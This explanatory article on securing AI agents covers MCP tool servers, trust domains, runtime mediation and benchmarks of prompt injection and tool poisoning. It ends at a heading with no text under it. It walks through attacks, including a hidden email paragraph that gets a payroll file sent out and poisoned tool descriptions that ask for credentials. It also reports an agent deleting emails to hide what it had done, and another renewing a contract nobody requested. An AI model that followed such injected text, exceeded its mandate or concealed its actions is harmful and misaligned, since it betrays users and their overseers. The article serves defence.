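# Trust domains and runtime monitoring for AI agents that use many tools

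## How an agent uses tools, and how one bad component reaches the rest

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it can request tool calls and then read the results. A tool is an ordinary function in a computer program, such as one that searches the web, opens a file or sends an email. Tools let a model that only writes text act on mailboxes, code and bank accounts. They also bring text written by strangers into the model's input. Anyone who can place text there, or who controls one of the tools, may be able to misuse all the agent's other tools.

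Security engineers have two main defenses. They can divide an agent's tools, data and permissions into trust domains, so that an attack on one domain does little harm in another. If any part of a domain is compromised, they treat the whole domain as compromised. They can also add a runtime monitor, which is software that observes the agent's calls while it runs, or soon after, and blocks, pauses or reports calls the agent should not make. Both defenses act on the system that connects a model to its tools.

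### The agent loop

A language model cannot run a tool. It takes in text and puts out text, and the software around it does the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, describe the usual arrangement:

1. The user types a request. The software adds it to a list of messages that opens with the developer's standing instructions, and attaches a description of every available tool and its parameters.
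2. The software turns all of this into a single string and feeds it to the model. The string is the context: all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output.
3. The model produces either an answer in plain language or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. A tool call is text like any other output, but it has a fixed structure that the software can recognise and parse.
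4. The software runs the call, or refuses to. If it runs the call, it appends the result to the list of messages and goes back to step 2.
5. Once the model produces an answer and no call, the software shows the answer to the user and stops.

The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next. In the simplest design, which Costa and colleagues call the basic planner, the software passes on every call the model requests, so step 4 contains no check. Most defences against a hijacked agent add something at that step.

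The same paper models a tool as a function that takes the current state of some shared store of data, *d*, together with the arguments, and returns a new state and a result:

*f* : (*d*, arguments) → (*d′*, result)

One tool can therefore influence another in two ways. Its result enters the context, where it may affect which call the model makes next. Any change it makes to the store may also reach any tool that reads the store afterwards, perhaps days later and in another session.

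Take an office assistant, an agent that a company gives to its staff, with five tools.

| Tool | What it does | Who can write the text it returns |
|---|---|---|
| web_search | Sends a query to a search engine and returns pages | Anyone with a website |
| read_inbox | Returns the user's recent emails | Anyone who knows the user's address |
| read_payroll | Returns the file of staff salaries and bank details | The payroll office |
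| send_email | Sends a message to any address | Nobody outside (it returns a confirmation) |
| post_to_chat | Posts a message in a company chat channel | Nobody outside (it returns a confirmation) |

Calls to send_email and post_to_chat are consequential because they change something or send data out. The first three tools seem only to read data, though web_search is a doubtful case because its query leaves the company. Costa and colleagues note that even a public web search can have effects that outsiders observe, for instance in a website's visitor statistics.

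### What the Model Context Protocol adds

The office assistant's developer could write all five tools, but many developers now install tools that other people have written. They usually do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released as open source in November 2024.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a desktop chat program or a coding tool. It holds the conversation, deals with the model and enforces permissions. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. The host creates a separate client for each server, which is a connector inside the host that links the two.

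To find out which tools a server offers, the client sends it a tools/list request. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a parameter schema and a description in ordinary language. The host puts these definitions into the context, and the model uses the descriptions to judge which tool suits the task. If the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a tools/call request with the tool's name and arguments, then passes the reply back to the model. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes a message flow in which a server can also notify the client during use that its list of tools has changed, and the client then fetches the new definitions.

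A server may run on someone else's machine or on the user's own. If it runs on the user's machine, the host starts it as a subprocess. The Model Context Protocol setup guide uses a file server as its example and warns that it "runs with your user account permissions", so it can do anything to files that the user could do by hand. The guide has the user list the folders the server may open, but the host passes that list to the server as an argument, and the server's own code has to enforce it. A malicious server installed the same way could ignore the list, and the operating system would not stop it.

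Developers now routinely install such programs. In a July 2026 release post, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

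*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives the best count of the tools themselves. It found 177,436 public tools on 19,388 servers by February 2026, up from roughly 4,888 tools in January 2025. The paper separates tools that read or analyse from "action" tools, which modify something outside the agent. Action tools are 36% of the total, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools that operate a whole browser or computer drove much of this increase. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 to 1,578 over roughly the last year of that period.

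The 65% should be read with caution because it measures installations rather than calls and covers only the 3,854 servers with download records. Stein also credits each download to every tool on the server, so a developer who installs a package for its reading tools adds to the count for action tools. The figure leaves out ready-made connectors inside chat products. It is also true that not every listed server works. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that only 48.8% of 400 servers drawn at random from a registry census of 24,135 completed the opening exchange with a client. The upward trend is better supported, since Stein also finds it among tools from registered companies, where the share rose from 21% to 71%.

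### Why a shared context matters

Under MCP's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the full history stays with the host. So the program behind web_search cannot request salaries directly from the program behind read_payroll.

This separation applies between programs, but not within the model's context, where the host combines the results from all its servers. The output of web_search appears there alongside the user's request and the description of send_email. A server that cannot contact another server can therefore still return text that the model reads before deciding how to use that other server.

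The sentence would be harmless if the model could treat it only as data. Databases offer something close to this, because a programmer can send the command and the user's input separately, and the database will not execute the input. A language model receives both in a single string. The software marks each message with the role of its source (developer, user, model or tool), but the marks are part of the same string, and developers can only train a model to give some roles more weight than others. Well-chosen text may still overcome that training. Costa and colleagues class defences of this sort as probabilistic for this reason, since they may catch a given attack but can't guarantee it.

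In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attack is called indirect because the hostile text comes from that content and isn't typed in by the user, who is usually the victim.

### What an attacker can take over

An attacker can enter through several components, and the entry point determines how much the attacker controls.

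An attack through a document, web page or email takes the least effort. The attacker controls only some of the text that an honest tool returns, so the attack works only if the agent reads that text and the model follows it. But the attacker doesn't have to break into anything, and to reach the office assistant needs only the user's email address.

A tool description gives the attacker a better position, because the host loads it before the user's task begins. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description, and these can work even if the model never calls that tool. *MCP Security Best Practices*, a practitioners' guide, gives the example of a tool that claims to search local files but whose description contains a hidden clause telling the model to also read the user's cloud credentials and pass them along in a parameter that looks unrelated. Approval at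 installation is weak protection. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change a description at any time without any action by the victim, and the guide adds that most hosts do not compare current definitions with earlier ones. Some proposed defences do not cover this attack because they assume that tool descriptions are trusted, as Costa and colleagues do in their threat model.

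An attacker who controls a tool server controls its code, including the descriptions and results it returns, so both of the attacks above are still possible. The server also receives every argument the model sends to it. If it runs locally with the user's permissions, it may not need the model at all, because it can open the payroll file on the disk and upload it while the agent is idle. The attacker doesn't have to have written the server, since a flaw in a legitimate one may be enough. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports that an automated code analysis flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers for potential vulnerabilities, though a flag only means that the server needs closer inspection.

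An attacker can also reach an agent through another agent. Suppose the office assistant hands research jobs to a second agent that browses the web. An attacker who hijacks the second agent can use its tools and controls the report it returns. That report may be more dangerous than the stranger's web page behind it, because the report comes from a colleague's system, in fluent prose and the expected format, and a developer may have told the assistant to act on it.

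The last component is the model itself. Someone may have tampered with its training, or the training may have left it with aims its developer did not intend. Because the model makes the calls, either fault affects its choice of every tool and argument, as well as anything it writes about its reasons, even without hostile text from outside. The model can still act only through its tools. Stein notes that a misaligned model confined to reasoning tools can deceive its user, but whether a bad tendency becomes a harmful action depends on the tools available to it. A model can also cause harm through plain error, such as misreading a request and sending the wrong file to the wrong person.

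### From one email to the payroll file

A member of the personnel department asks the office assistant to summarise the weekend's emails and send the summary to her manager. The model requests read_inbox, and the software appends eleven messages to the context. Ten are ordinary. The eleventh comes from an outside address and looks like a reminder about an audit. Below the signature, the email contains a paragraph in white type on a white background, instructing any assistant handling this mailbox to first send the current payroll file to the auditor at a given address.

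The user would never see that paragraph, but read_inbox returns plain text, in which it looks like the rest of the text. The software then passes the enlarged context to the model. If the model follows the paragraph's instructions, its next output is a call to read_payroll. The user works in personnel and is allowed to read the file, so the tool returns it, and the context now contains salaries and bank details as well as the emails. The model then requests send_email, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the file as the body. After that, it writes the summary, sends it to the manager, and accurately reports that the task is done.

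No tool malfunctioned, and no call exceeded the user's permissions. The attacker had no access to the payroll file, so they used a program that did. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because a party with less authority tricks it into misusing its own. The same problem can occur between the host and a server. Schneider observes that MCP does not inherently give a server the identity of the user behind a request, so a server with broad privileges may carry out an action for someone who is not entitled to it.

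The leak required a stranger's text, a private file and a way to send data out, and the office assistant has more than one tool for some of these. The paragraph could have come from a web page. If the company removed send_email, the model could still put a salary into a search query or post the file in a chat channel that includes outside contractors.

The host might also have prompted the user to approve each call, as the MCP setup guide describes. Costa and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests lead to fatigue, and people confirm without reading. This user had asked for an email to go out, so she will probably approve the first request to send one, and she may well approve a second a few seconds later.

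## What a trust domain is and where to draw its boundary

In the payroll theft, one email let an attacker use every tool the office assistant had. A trust domain is a set of tools, data and permissions that a designer treats as all compromised if any one of them is. The office assistant has a single domain containing its five tools, the inbox, the payroll file, the user's permissions and the model's context. The context is included because all the tools share it.

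This is a worst-case assumption, since the model might well ignore the white paragraph in the email.

Many current agents have only one domain. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied four popular open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw). They report that in many such agents the model, tools, memory and file access all operate in the same "application-level trust domain". *AgentKernel* (2026) uses the term differently, dividing an agent's surroundings by stage into an untrusted input world, a protected core and an output world where tools run. According to the paper, most frameworks leave the crossings between these stages unguarded. In those frameworks, the three stages form one domain in the sense used here, because an email's text can pass through all of them and reach send_email.

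### Sandboxes, permissions and labels

A sandbox restricts where code runs and what it can touch. IronClaw runs some of its tools in a sandbox with access to a single working folder and a list of approved web addresses, while NemoClaw sandboxes the whole agent. Both protect the user's machine, but neither divides the context. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents had at least partial sandboxing, but none had process isolation, which would give each tool's work its own context. If the company ran web_search and read_payroll in two sandboxes, neither program could open the other's files, but the model could still read a web page and then request the payroll.

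A permission defines what one identity may do, and every call in the payroll theft stayed within the user's permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, describes a case with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. A permission check covers one action by one identity, whereas a trust domain groups all the permissions that a single compromise would expose.

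A label is a mark on data noting, for instance, that a stranger could have written it. The label travels with the data and has no effect until a program checks it.

### What makes a boundary count

A boundary separates two trust domains only if they have separate authority, everything that passes between them goes through a mediator (a program that checks what crosses), and no member of either domain can alter the mediator.

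Separate authority means that a compromised member on one side cannot use the permissions of the other. This applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires. For example, Pirch and colleagues would deny a weather add-on access to private emails. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) counts authority by independent credentials rather than by agents, so two agents that share a password would count as one. The paper also treats the right to send a message, the right to approve an action and the ability to carry it out as separate relations, so an agent that can message another agent does not thereby gain the right to approve an action or the ability to carry it out.

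Developers sometimes rely on a tool's origin instead of separating authority, because they think tools from a trusted publisher can share a domain. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a defence for agents built into web browsers, can veto any tool that lacks a valid credential from the browser. In the paper's evaluation, the veto never triggered against an attacker from the same origin, because every tool registered at that origin receives a valid credential.

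The ban on unmediated channels covers files, memory and network connections as well as the context. Operating systems already work this way when a user chains several programs together. No program can read another's memory, and they exchange results only through explicit channels. If an early program reads a protected file, later programs receive the contents only if that program passes them on. An agent's tools share a context, so they lack this separation.

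In an operating system, every request for access must pass through the reference monitor, and ordinary programs cannot change it. The rules about channels and about the mediator restate these two properties. Engineers also want a reference monitor to be small enough to examine thoroughly, and operating-system designers have long tried to reduce privileged code for the same reason.

The file server described earlier fails the mediator condition because its own code enforces the list of folders it may open. Many agents also fail it, though less visibly. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied enforce file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. They also describe how an add-on could overwrite a helper script, so that the agent's call to a trusted tool runs the attacker's version instead.

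*KAIJU* (2026) proposes a gate that the model cannot influence. Each tool's author declares how much impact the tool has, a separate authority decides on access, and the session's purpose comes from the deployment's configuration or an authenticated caller. The paper argues that if the model could set that purpose, it would in effect be approving its own actions. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, similarly treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking before anything runs. On either view, a model cannot mediate its own calls, however well it is trained.

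### Do all boundary failures share one cause?

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to list the places where isolation fails. It surveys work available through June 2026 and sorts it by five boundaries.

| Boundary | What should stay separate | A failure the survey places there |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | The user's requests and the developer's instructions | A user's prompt overrides the hidden instructions |
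| Agent and tool | Tool descriptions or results and commands | A tool's description biases which tool the model picks |
| Agent and execution | The model's decisions and real actions | An agent runs harmful code or submits the wrong form |
| Agent and agent | One agent's message and control over another | A compromised agent passes malicious instructions to its peers |
| System and environment | Outside content and commands | A web page contains hidden instructions |

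The survey gives each interface *i* a contract Γᵢ = (*Tᵢ*, *Aᵢ*, *Cᵢ*, *Sᵢ*), which sets the trust, authority, capability and state that a transfer across it may have. A transfer violates the contract only when its effective attributes exceed these limits. For a chain of transfers *x*₁, …, *xₙ*, the survey assigns the failure to the earliest interface violated and counts everything later as propagation. By this rule, the payroll theft began at the interface between system and environment, when the model gave a stranger's email the authority of an instruction, and the two harmful calls were propagation.

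Even this case takes some judgement. The survey lists emails under the environment, but it places hidden instructions in tool results at the boundary between agent and tool, and read_inbox returned the email as a tool result. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that many papers involve several boundaries and that assigning them is partly a matter of judgement.

Their larger claim is that failures which look different on the surface often share one cause, the loss of isolation at a boundary. Prompt injection, tool poisoning and infection between agents fit it well, because in each of them text gains an authority that its source never had. Other cases in the survey fit less easily:

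- An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a robot's vision system misperceive a scene. The image remains an observation throughout, and the model simply gets it wrong.
- In some attacks on retrieval systems, which look up documents for a model to read, the planted document contains false evidence and no instruction. The agent treats it as information, which is what the document is there for.
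- Harmful fine-tuning changes the model itself before any session begins.
- In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record is in a database from the answers to questions that the system may be quite willing to take.

The survey's definition can be stretched to cover these. False evidence, for example, might count as a document that received more trust than its contract allowed. But if the designer writes the contract after the failure, almost any failure will violate it, and "loss of isolation" means little more than that something went wrong. The survey's method could not settle the matter either, because the researchers recorded a first violated boundary for every paper and describe no category for a failure without one.

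*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) covers much of the same ground and names four kinds of failure: information flow, provenance, privilege and state. These are close to the four terms of the contract, so the two surveys disagree less about what goes wrong than about whether to treat it as a single problem. Papers also differ in how many boundaries they draw. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) has a different set of five, defined by the operation that untrusted data is about to reach, and Pirch and colleagues have three.

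The single cause is therefore plausible for attacks in which text gains authority, which are the attacks that trust domains can contain. A boundary does little against a false document that the agent was supposed to read. The five boundaries also help decide where checks belong, but not which tools can safely share a domain.

### The combination rule

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending them the data. In terms of trust domains, injected text can cause a leak only if the same domain contains an untrusted source, a private store and a way to send data out.

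The ways data can leave a system can be hard to spot. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, and any link shown to the user to click. Willison (2025) also reports an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page with instructions in one-pixel type led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's files, then send them out by having a browsing agent visit a malicious site. Browsing can send data out because the address of the page can contain the stolen data.

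One server may supply all three ingredients of a data leak: untrusted input, private data, and a way to send data out. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code repositories, and create pull requests, which are proposed changes that others may be able to see. Putting that server in its own domain would still leave these functions together, so the boundary has to separate them.

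Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It says an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs (A), having access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and changing state or communicating externally (C). Willison's rule covers only data theft, while Meta's also covers harmful actions such as deleting files or making payments. Unlike Willison, Meta counts the properties per session, so an agent may start again with a fresh context and a different pair. When a task needs all three, Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely, but Meta allows it with human approval or another reliable check.

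Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of state changes but objected to a diagram in which Meta labelled the pair A and C "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can write only to systems that do not matter. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on how well the designer decides which systems matter.

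Both rules assume an attacker who supplies text to the agent. If the model makes a mistake, or someone has tampered with its training, access to a private data store and a way to send data out are enough for data to leak. OpenAI's guide calls this combination a disclosure path and advises security teams to review tools together as well as individually.

### Counting the leak paths

The combination rule allows a simple count. For each domain *D*, let *s* be the number of untrusted sources, *p* the number of private stores and *e* the number of ways out. The number of leak paths is the product, added up over all domains:

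*L* = Σ *s*(*D*) × *p*(*D*) × *e*(*D*)

The office assistant has two untrusted sources (web_search and read_inbox), two private data stores (the inbox and the payroll file) and three ways to send data out (send_email, post_to_chat and web_search, whose query leaves the company).

| Arrangement | Count in each domain | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|
| All five tools together | 2 × 2 × 3 | 12 |
| web_search and post_to_chat in a second domain | Mail and payroll: 1 × 2 × 1; web and chat: 1 × 0 × 2 | 2 |
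| read_payroll also in a domain of its own | Mail: 1 × 1 × 1; web and chat: 1 × 0 × 2; payroll: 0 × 1 × 0 | 1 |

Cutting the number of paths from 12 to 1 does not reduce the risk by the same proportion, because an attacker needs only one path, and the remaining one, from a stranger's email to the rest of the inbox and out through send_email, is among the easiest to try. The larger gain is that an attacker can no longer use injected text to reach the payroll file. The count also covers only non-malicious tools that return hostile text. It excludes malicious servers, and one with its own network connection can send data out without using send_email.

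A count of zero does not make a domain safe either. The web and chat domain has no private store, yet a hostile page could make the assistant post a link to a fake login page in the company's chat. If the company regards its chat as a sensitive system, the domain has all three properties in Meta's rule and therefore requires supervision.

All these figures assume that no text crosses between domains. If, in the arrangement with two leak paths, the assistant may carry search results into the mail and payroll domain, web pages become a second source there and the count rises to 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. If text may only go the other way, the count is 10. Instructions in emails can then cause text from either private store to be sent through any of the three ways out, which makes 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 paths. Instructions in web pages can do the same with the private text that has reached their domain, but only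 through the two ways out there, which adds 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If text may go in both directions, the count is 12 again, regardless of how many domains the diagram shows.

A designer could reach zero by giving each of the five tools its own domain, but then the assistant could no longer read an email and answer it.

The count also goes out of date. OpenAI's guide warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination, and recommends holding back the new function until someone has reviewed it.

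### Cases that resist a clean boundary

An email account brings in text from strangers, stores private messages and can send data out. Separating read_inbox from send_email would close the last leak path, but the assistant would lose most of its usefulness, and read_inbox alone would still mix strangers' text with private messages. Meta describes three designs for a similar assistant, which it calls Email-Bot. The first reads mail only from trusted senders, the second has no access to anything sensitive, and the third sends new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

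Each of these designs has a drawback. In the first, a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message with the hidden paragraph still in it. The second is of little use to someone who wants help with a real inbox. Restricting recipients is less of a burden for the personnel officer, whose summary goes to her manager, but it doesn't limit other actions. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant asking it to forward password-reset messages and then delete them. A limit on recipients might stop the forwarding, but an assistant that can delete mail could still delete the messages. Moving the boundary cannot solve this, so the company has to add rules for individual calls inside the domain.

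Long-term memory can join domains that look separate. Pirch and colleagues describe agents that keep lasting notes in text files and condense old conversations into them when the context fills up. Malicious text may survive that process and influence later work. If the web and mail domains share a notes file, the file is an unmediated channel between them, and instructions from a web page the agent read on Monday can affect an email it sends on Thursday. Long-term memory also weakens Meta's count by session, because an agent that loads old notes into a new session brings in text from earlier ones. The company can give each domain its own memory. Otherwise it should count the shared file as an untrusted source wherever the agent reads it, and keep private data out of it.

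Some tasks need two domains. For example, to check whether a new colleague's salary is in line with the market, the personnel officer's agent needs both the payroll file and the web. Meta suggests a one-way switch, in which the agent first searches the web without access to private data, and the software then disables outside communication before the agent opens the internal system. Text from a hostile page stays in the context and may still distort the answer. But it should have no way to send the salary out, as long as the software also blocks images and links in the answer and never restores outside communication to that context.

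The order of the steps matters because if the agent must first look up the colleague's job title in the payroll file, the search query takes private information out. A mediator could let through only a title from a fixed list of 16, which conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits per crossing, whereas a free-text query might contain the whole file. But once search results come back to the payroll side, a hostile page could try to use even this channel by influencing which titles the agent asks about next. A hundred crossings could carry 400 bits, enough for about twenty salaries, so the mediator should also limit the number of crossings. If the task needs free text in both directions, the two domains are one until the task ends, and Meta's rule would require a person or another reliable check to supervise the task.

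## Running tools separately, and what a compromised server can still do

The office assistant's tools share one context, so a stranger's email can influence a call to any of them. To put the tools in separate trust domains, a designer has to split the context and give each part its own model. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built this way and compares it with an ordinary one.

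### IsolateGPT

IsolateGPT treats every application as untrusted. An application is a set of related tools from one developer, such as an email service. Each application runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own instance of a language model and its own memory. A central process, called the hub, receives the user's requests, uses a planner model to choose the applications, and starts the spokes it needs. The hub also has its own memory.

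The hub and the spokes each contain an operator, and all messages between them go through these operators. An operator is ordinary code with no language model in it, so it follows the same fixed steps even when a message contains hidden instructions that might mislead a model.

Suppose the user asks for the annual report on her cloud drive to be emailed to a colleague.

1. The hub's operator passes the request to the hub's planner, which reads the descriptions of the available applications. It picks the email application as the main one and the cloud drive as a helper.
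2. The operator fetches any useful data from the hub's memory, such as the colleague's address. With the user's permission, it starts the email spoke and passes on the request and the data.
3. The email spoke's model makes its own plan. It has a list of the functions the whole system supports, but the list does not show which applications the user has installed. It needs a file, so the spoke's operator requests a file retrieval function from the hub.
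4. The hub's operator checks this against the planner's original choice and shows the user a permission dialog, with a warning if the request was unexpected. If she agrees, it sends back the format that the request and the reply must follow.
5. The email spoke sends its request in that format, the hub relays it to the drive's spoke, and the file returns by the same route. The user approves the request and the reply. The operators discard any message in the wrong format.
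6. The user confirms the email before it goes out, because IsolateGPT requires her consent for any action that cannot be undone.

Suppose one of her emails contains a hidden instruction to fetch a confidential file from the drive and send it to a stranger. Wu and colleagues tried this with existing Gmail and Google Drive tools. In VanillaGPT, their ordinary agent, the model sent the file and then deleted both the attacker's email and its own. In IsolateGPT, the instruction could still mislead the email spoke's model, but that model had no access to the drive. It could only send the hub a request, which the user could refuse.

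The design is not meant to stop attacks that stay inside one application. The same paragraph could instruct the email spoke to forward other emails from the inbox, and only the confirmation in step 6 could stop it. This is the leak path that remained when the office assistant's payroll and web tools had their own domains.

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues extended a published set of prompt injection attacks to 1,598. Against VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. IsolateGPT showed a permission dialog in 7.6% of the attacks, always with a warning. The outcome of those attacks depended on the user's answer, so 7.6% is not a success rate, and the researchers did not test how real users would answer. The warnings also depend on the attacker requesting something the planner did not expect. If the user has asked for one file from a drive, a request for another file on the same drive would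 fit the plan, so the dialog might carry no warning.

The hub is also vulnerable, because its planner reads the descriptions of all the applications. Wu and colleagues assume that someone has vetted these descriptions before the applications reach a store. Without that vetting, a poisoned description could influence the model that chooses among all the spokes.

Isolation made the agent slower but not noticeably worse at its tasks. On 103 test queries, IsolateGPT and the agent without isolation both answered correctly whenever a query needed one application or several independent ones, and 95% of the time when applications had to work together.

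| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT, average time | IsolateGPT, average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No application | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One application | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several independent applications | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several applications working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Wu and colleagues report an overhead below 30% for three quarters of the queries. Much of that result comes from the 42 queries that used no application. The average time roughly doubled for queries that used several applications. These times exclude how long a user would take to answer permission requests, because the test software granted every permission automatically. On a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Some of the overhead is avoidable, because the prototype restarted every spoke for each query.

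### Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

Popular agents have not adopted this design. The four that Pirch and colleagues studied in 2026 keep successive tools in one shared context. They separate the tools' results only by accident, when an agent condenses a context that has grown too long. These agents rely mainly on sandboxes and other limits around the context.

Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks on each agent and sorted them by the defence that should have stopped them. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each agent in three of these groups.

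| Defence that should have stopped the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Process isolation | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The sandboxing attacks included overwriting the agent's own code and collecting stored credentials. All five worked against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, while the other three agents stopped 13 of 15 attempts. Those three stopped only 2 of 13 attempts to break process isolation, such as reading another user's session or another add-on's private log. A sandbox around the whole agent protects the computer, but it does little to protect the users and tools inside it from each other.

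IronClaw runs a tool in a sandbox if the agent calls it directly, but not if the call goes through an MCP server. Third-party servers are therefore outside the sandbox, though they may be the programs that most need one.

A network allow-list names the addresses that a program may contact, and software outside the program blocks the rest. IronClaw has such a list for its tools, yet Pirch and colleagues got it to fetch an arbitrary web page. Only NemoClaw, which filters the whole agent's traffic, blocked that attack. The filter has to cover email, messaging and shell commands as well as web requests, because an attacker can use any channel it misses. An attacker may even be able to send data out through an approved address. A file-sharing service, for example, hosts millions of accounts under one address, and one of them could belong to the attacker.

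Credentials also need limits on how long they last and what they allow. If an attacker copies a permanent key from a settings file, they can use it from anywhere until someone cancels it. A short-lived credential expires, perhaps after ten minutes, and may cover only one task. This makes a stolen copy less useful, but a program can still download many files before the credential expires.

A designer can also keep the credential away from the agent by using a proxy, a separate program that the agent's requests must pass through. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy checks the destination, attaches the right key, forwards the request and returns the reply. Hidden instructions can't make the model reveal a key that never enters its context. NemoClaw similarly stores credentials where the agent can't read them and sends the agent's traffic through a gateway, and the attempt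 to collect its credentials failed.

But such a proxy can become a confused deputy, because it may use its authority to carry out any request from the agent's side. If a hidden paragraph leads the office assistant to request the payroll file, the proxy attaches the payroll key as usual, and the attacker gets the file without needing the key. Pirch and colleagues relied on a similar weakness when they tried to send messages to people they chose. If they could not reuse an agent's messaging credentials, they had the agent send the messages, and they succeeded with all four agents. To prevent this, the proxy would have to check the operation, the user and the recipient as well as the destination. Giving the proxy a key with few permissions also limits the harm from any request that should have failed the check.

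### Attacks from the tool server

The attacks above mostly involve tools that are not themselves malicious. An attacker who runs one of the servers can also poison its tool descriptions.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow the instructions in a poisoned tool description. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases. Each case gave the model the definitions of a server's genuine tools plus one malicious definition, followed by a harmless user request. For instance, a fake security tool's description includes an instruction to read the user's private login key before any file operation, and the user then asks for a new file. The attack succeeds if the model uses a genuine tool to do what the attacker wants.

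Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time with OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. They worked best when the description contained an instruction to alter one argument in a call the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. Most of the failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model called the malicious tool itself. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes because the call is not stealthy, but it would still send its arguments to the attacker's server, so the success rate somewhat understates the risk.

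Wang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Their results on reasoning, a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, support this. With reasoning on, the attack success rate rose for all four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 14.0% to 41.8% for the smallest. The evidence on size is weaker, because the rates with reasoning on did not rise steadily with size. From the smallest model to the largest, they were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

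When Wang and colleagues moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, almost none of them worked. The researchers think a description has to tell the model when to act and give a plausible reason, and these attacks contained only the harmful command.

MCPTox examines the calls a model requests in response to a single message. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whole tasks of up to 20 steps on real servers. Each of its 245 cases combines an ordinary task with one of 20 types of attack. One program checks whether the user got the right result, and another checks whether the attacker reached their goal. In one case, the user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, and the agent makes a sensible plan but looks up Tesla instead because a poisoned definition changes the stock symbol.

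The attacks succeeded 29.8% to 48.2% of the time across 13 models, with GPT-5 at 37.6%. These rates include attacks that alter the host, which succeeded 81.9% of the time. A malicious server does not control the host, so the figures for tool descriptions are more relevant here. Descriptions that redirected the model to a different tool worked 70.6% of the time, while the other kinds of poisoned description averaged 19.1%.

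Zong and colleagues then added a safety warning to the user's requests. The attacks' average success rate fell from 39.9% to 38.7%, which could easily be chance. The warning helped against some attacks, including credential theft, but attacks using a malicious tool with a name similar to a trusted one succeeded more often.

Both benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better or worse. Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks against IronClaw with GPT-5.5, the newest model in these studies. GPT-5.5 carried out most of the attacks without objection, though some prompts needed rewording and one attack failed. These attacks mostly exploit missing barriers in the agent's software, so they don't measure how often GPT-5.5 would follow a poisoned description.

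### What servers do beyond their descriptions

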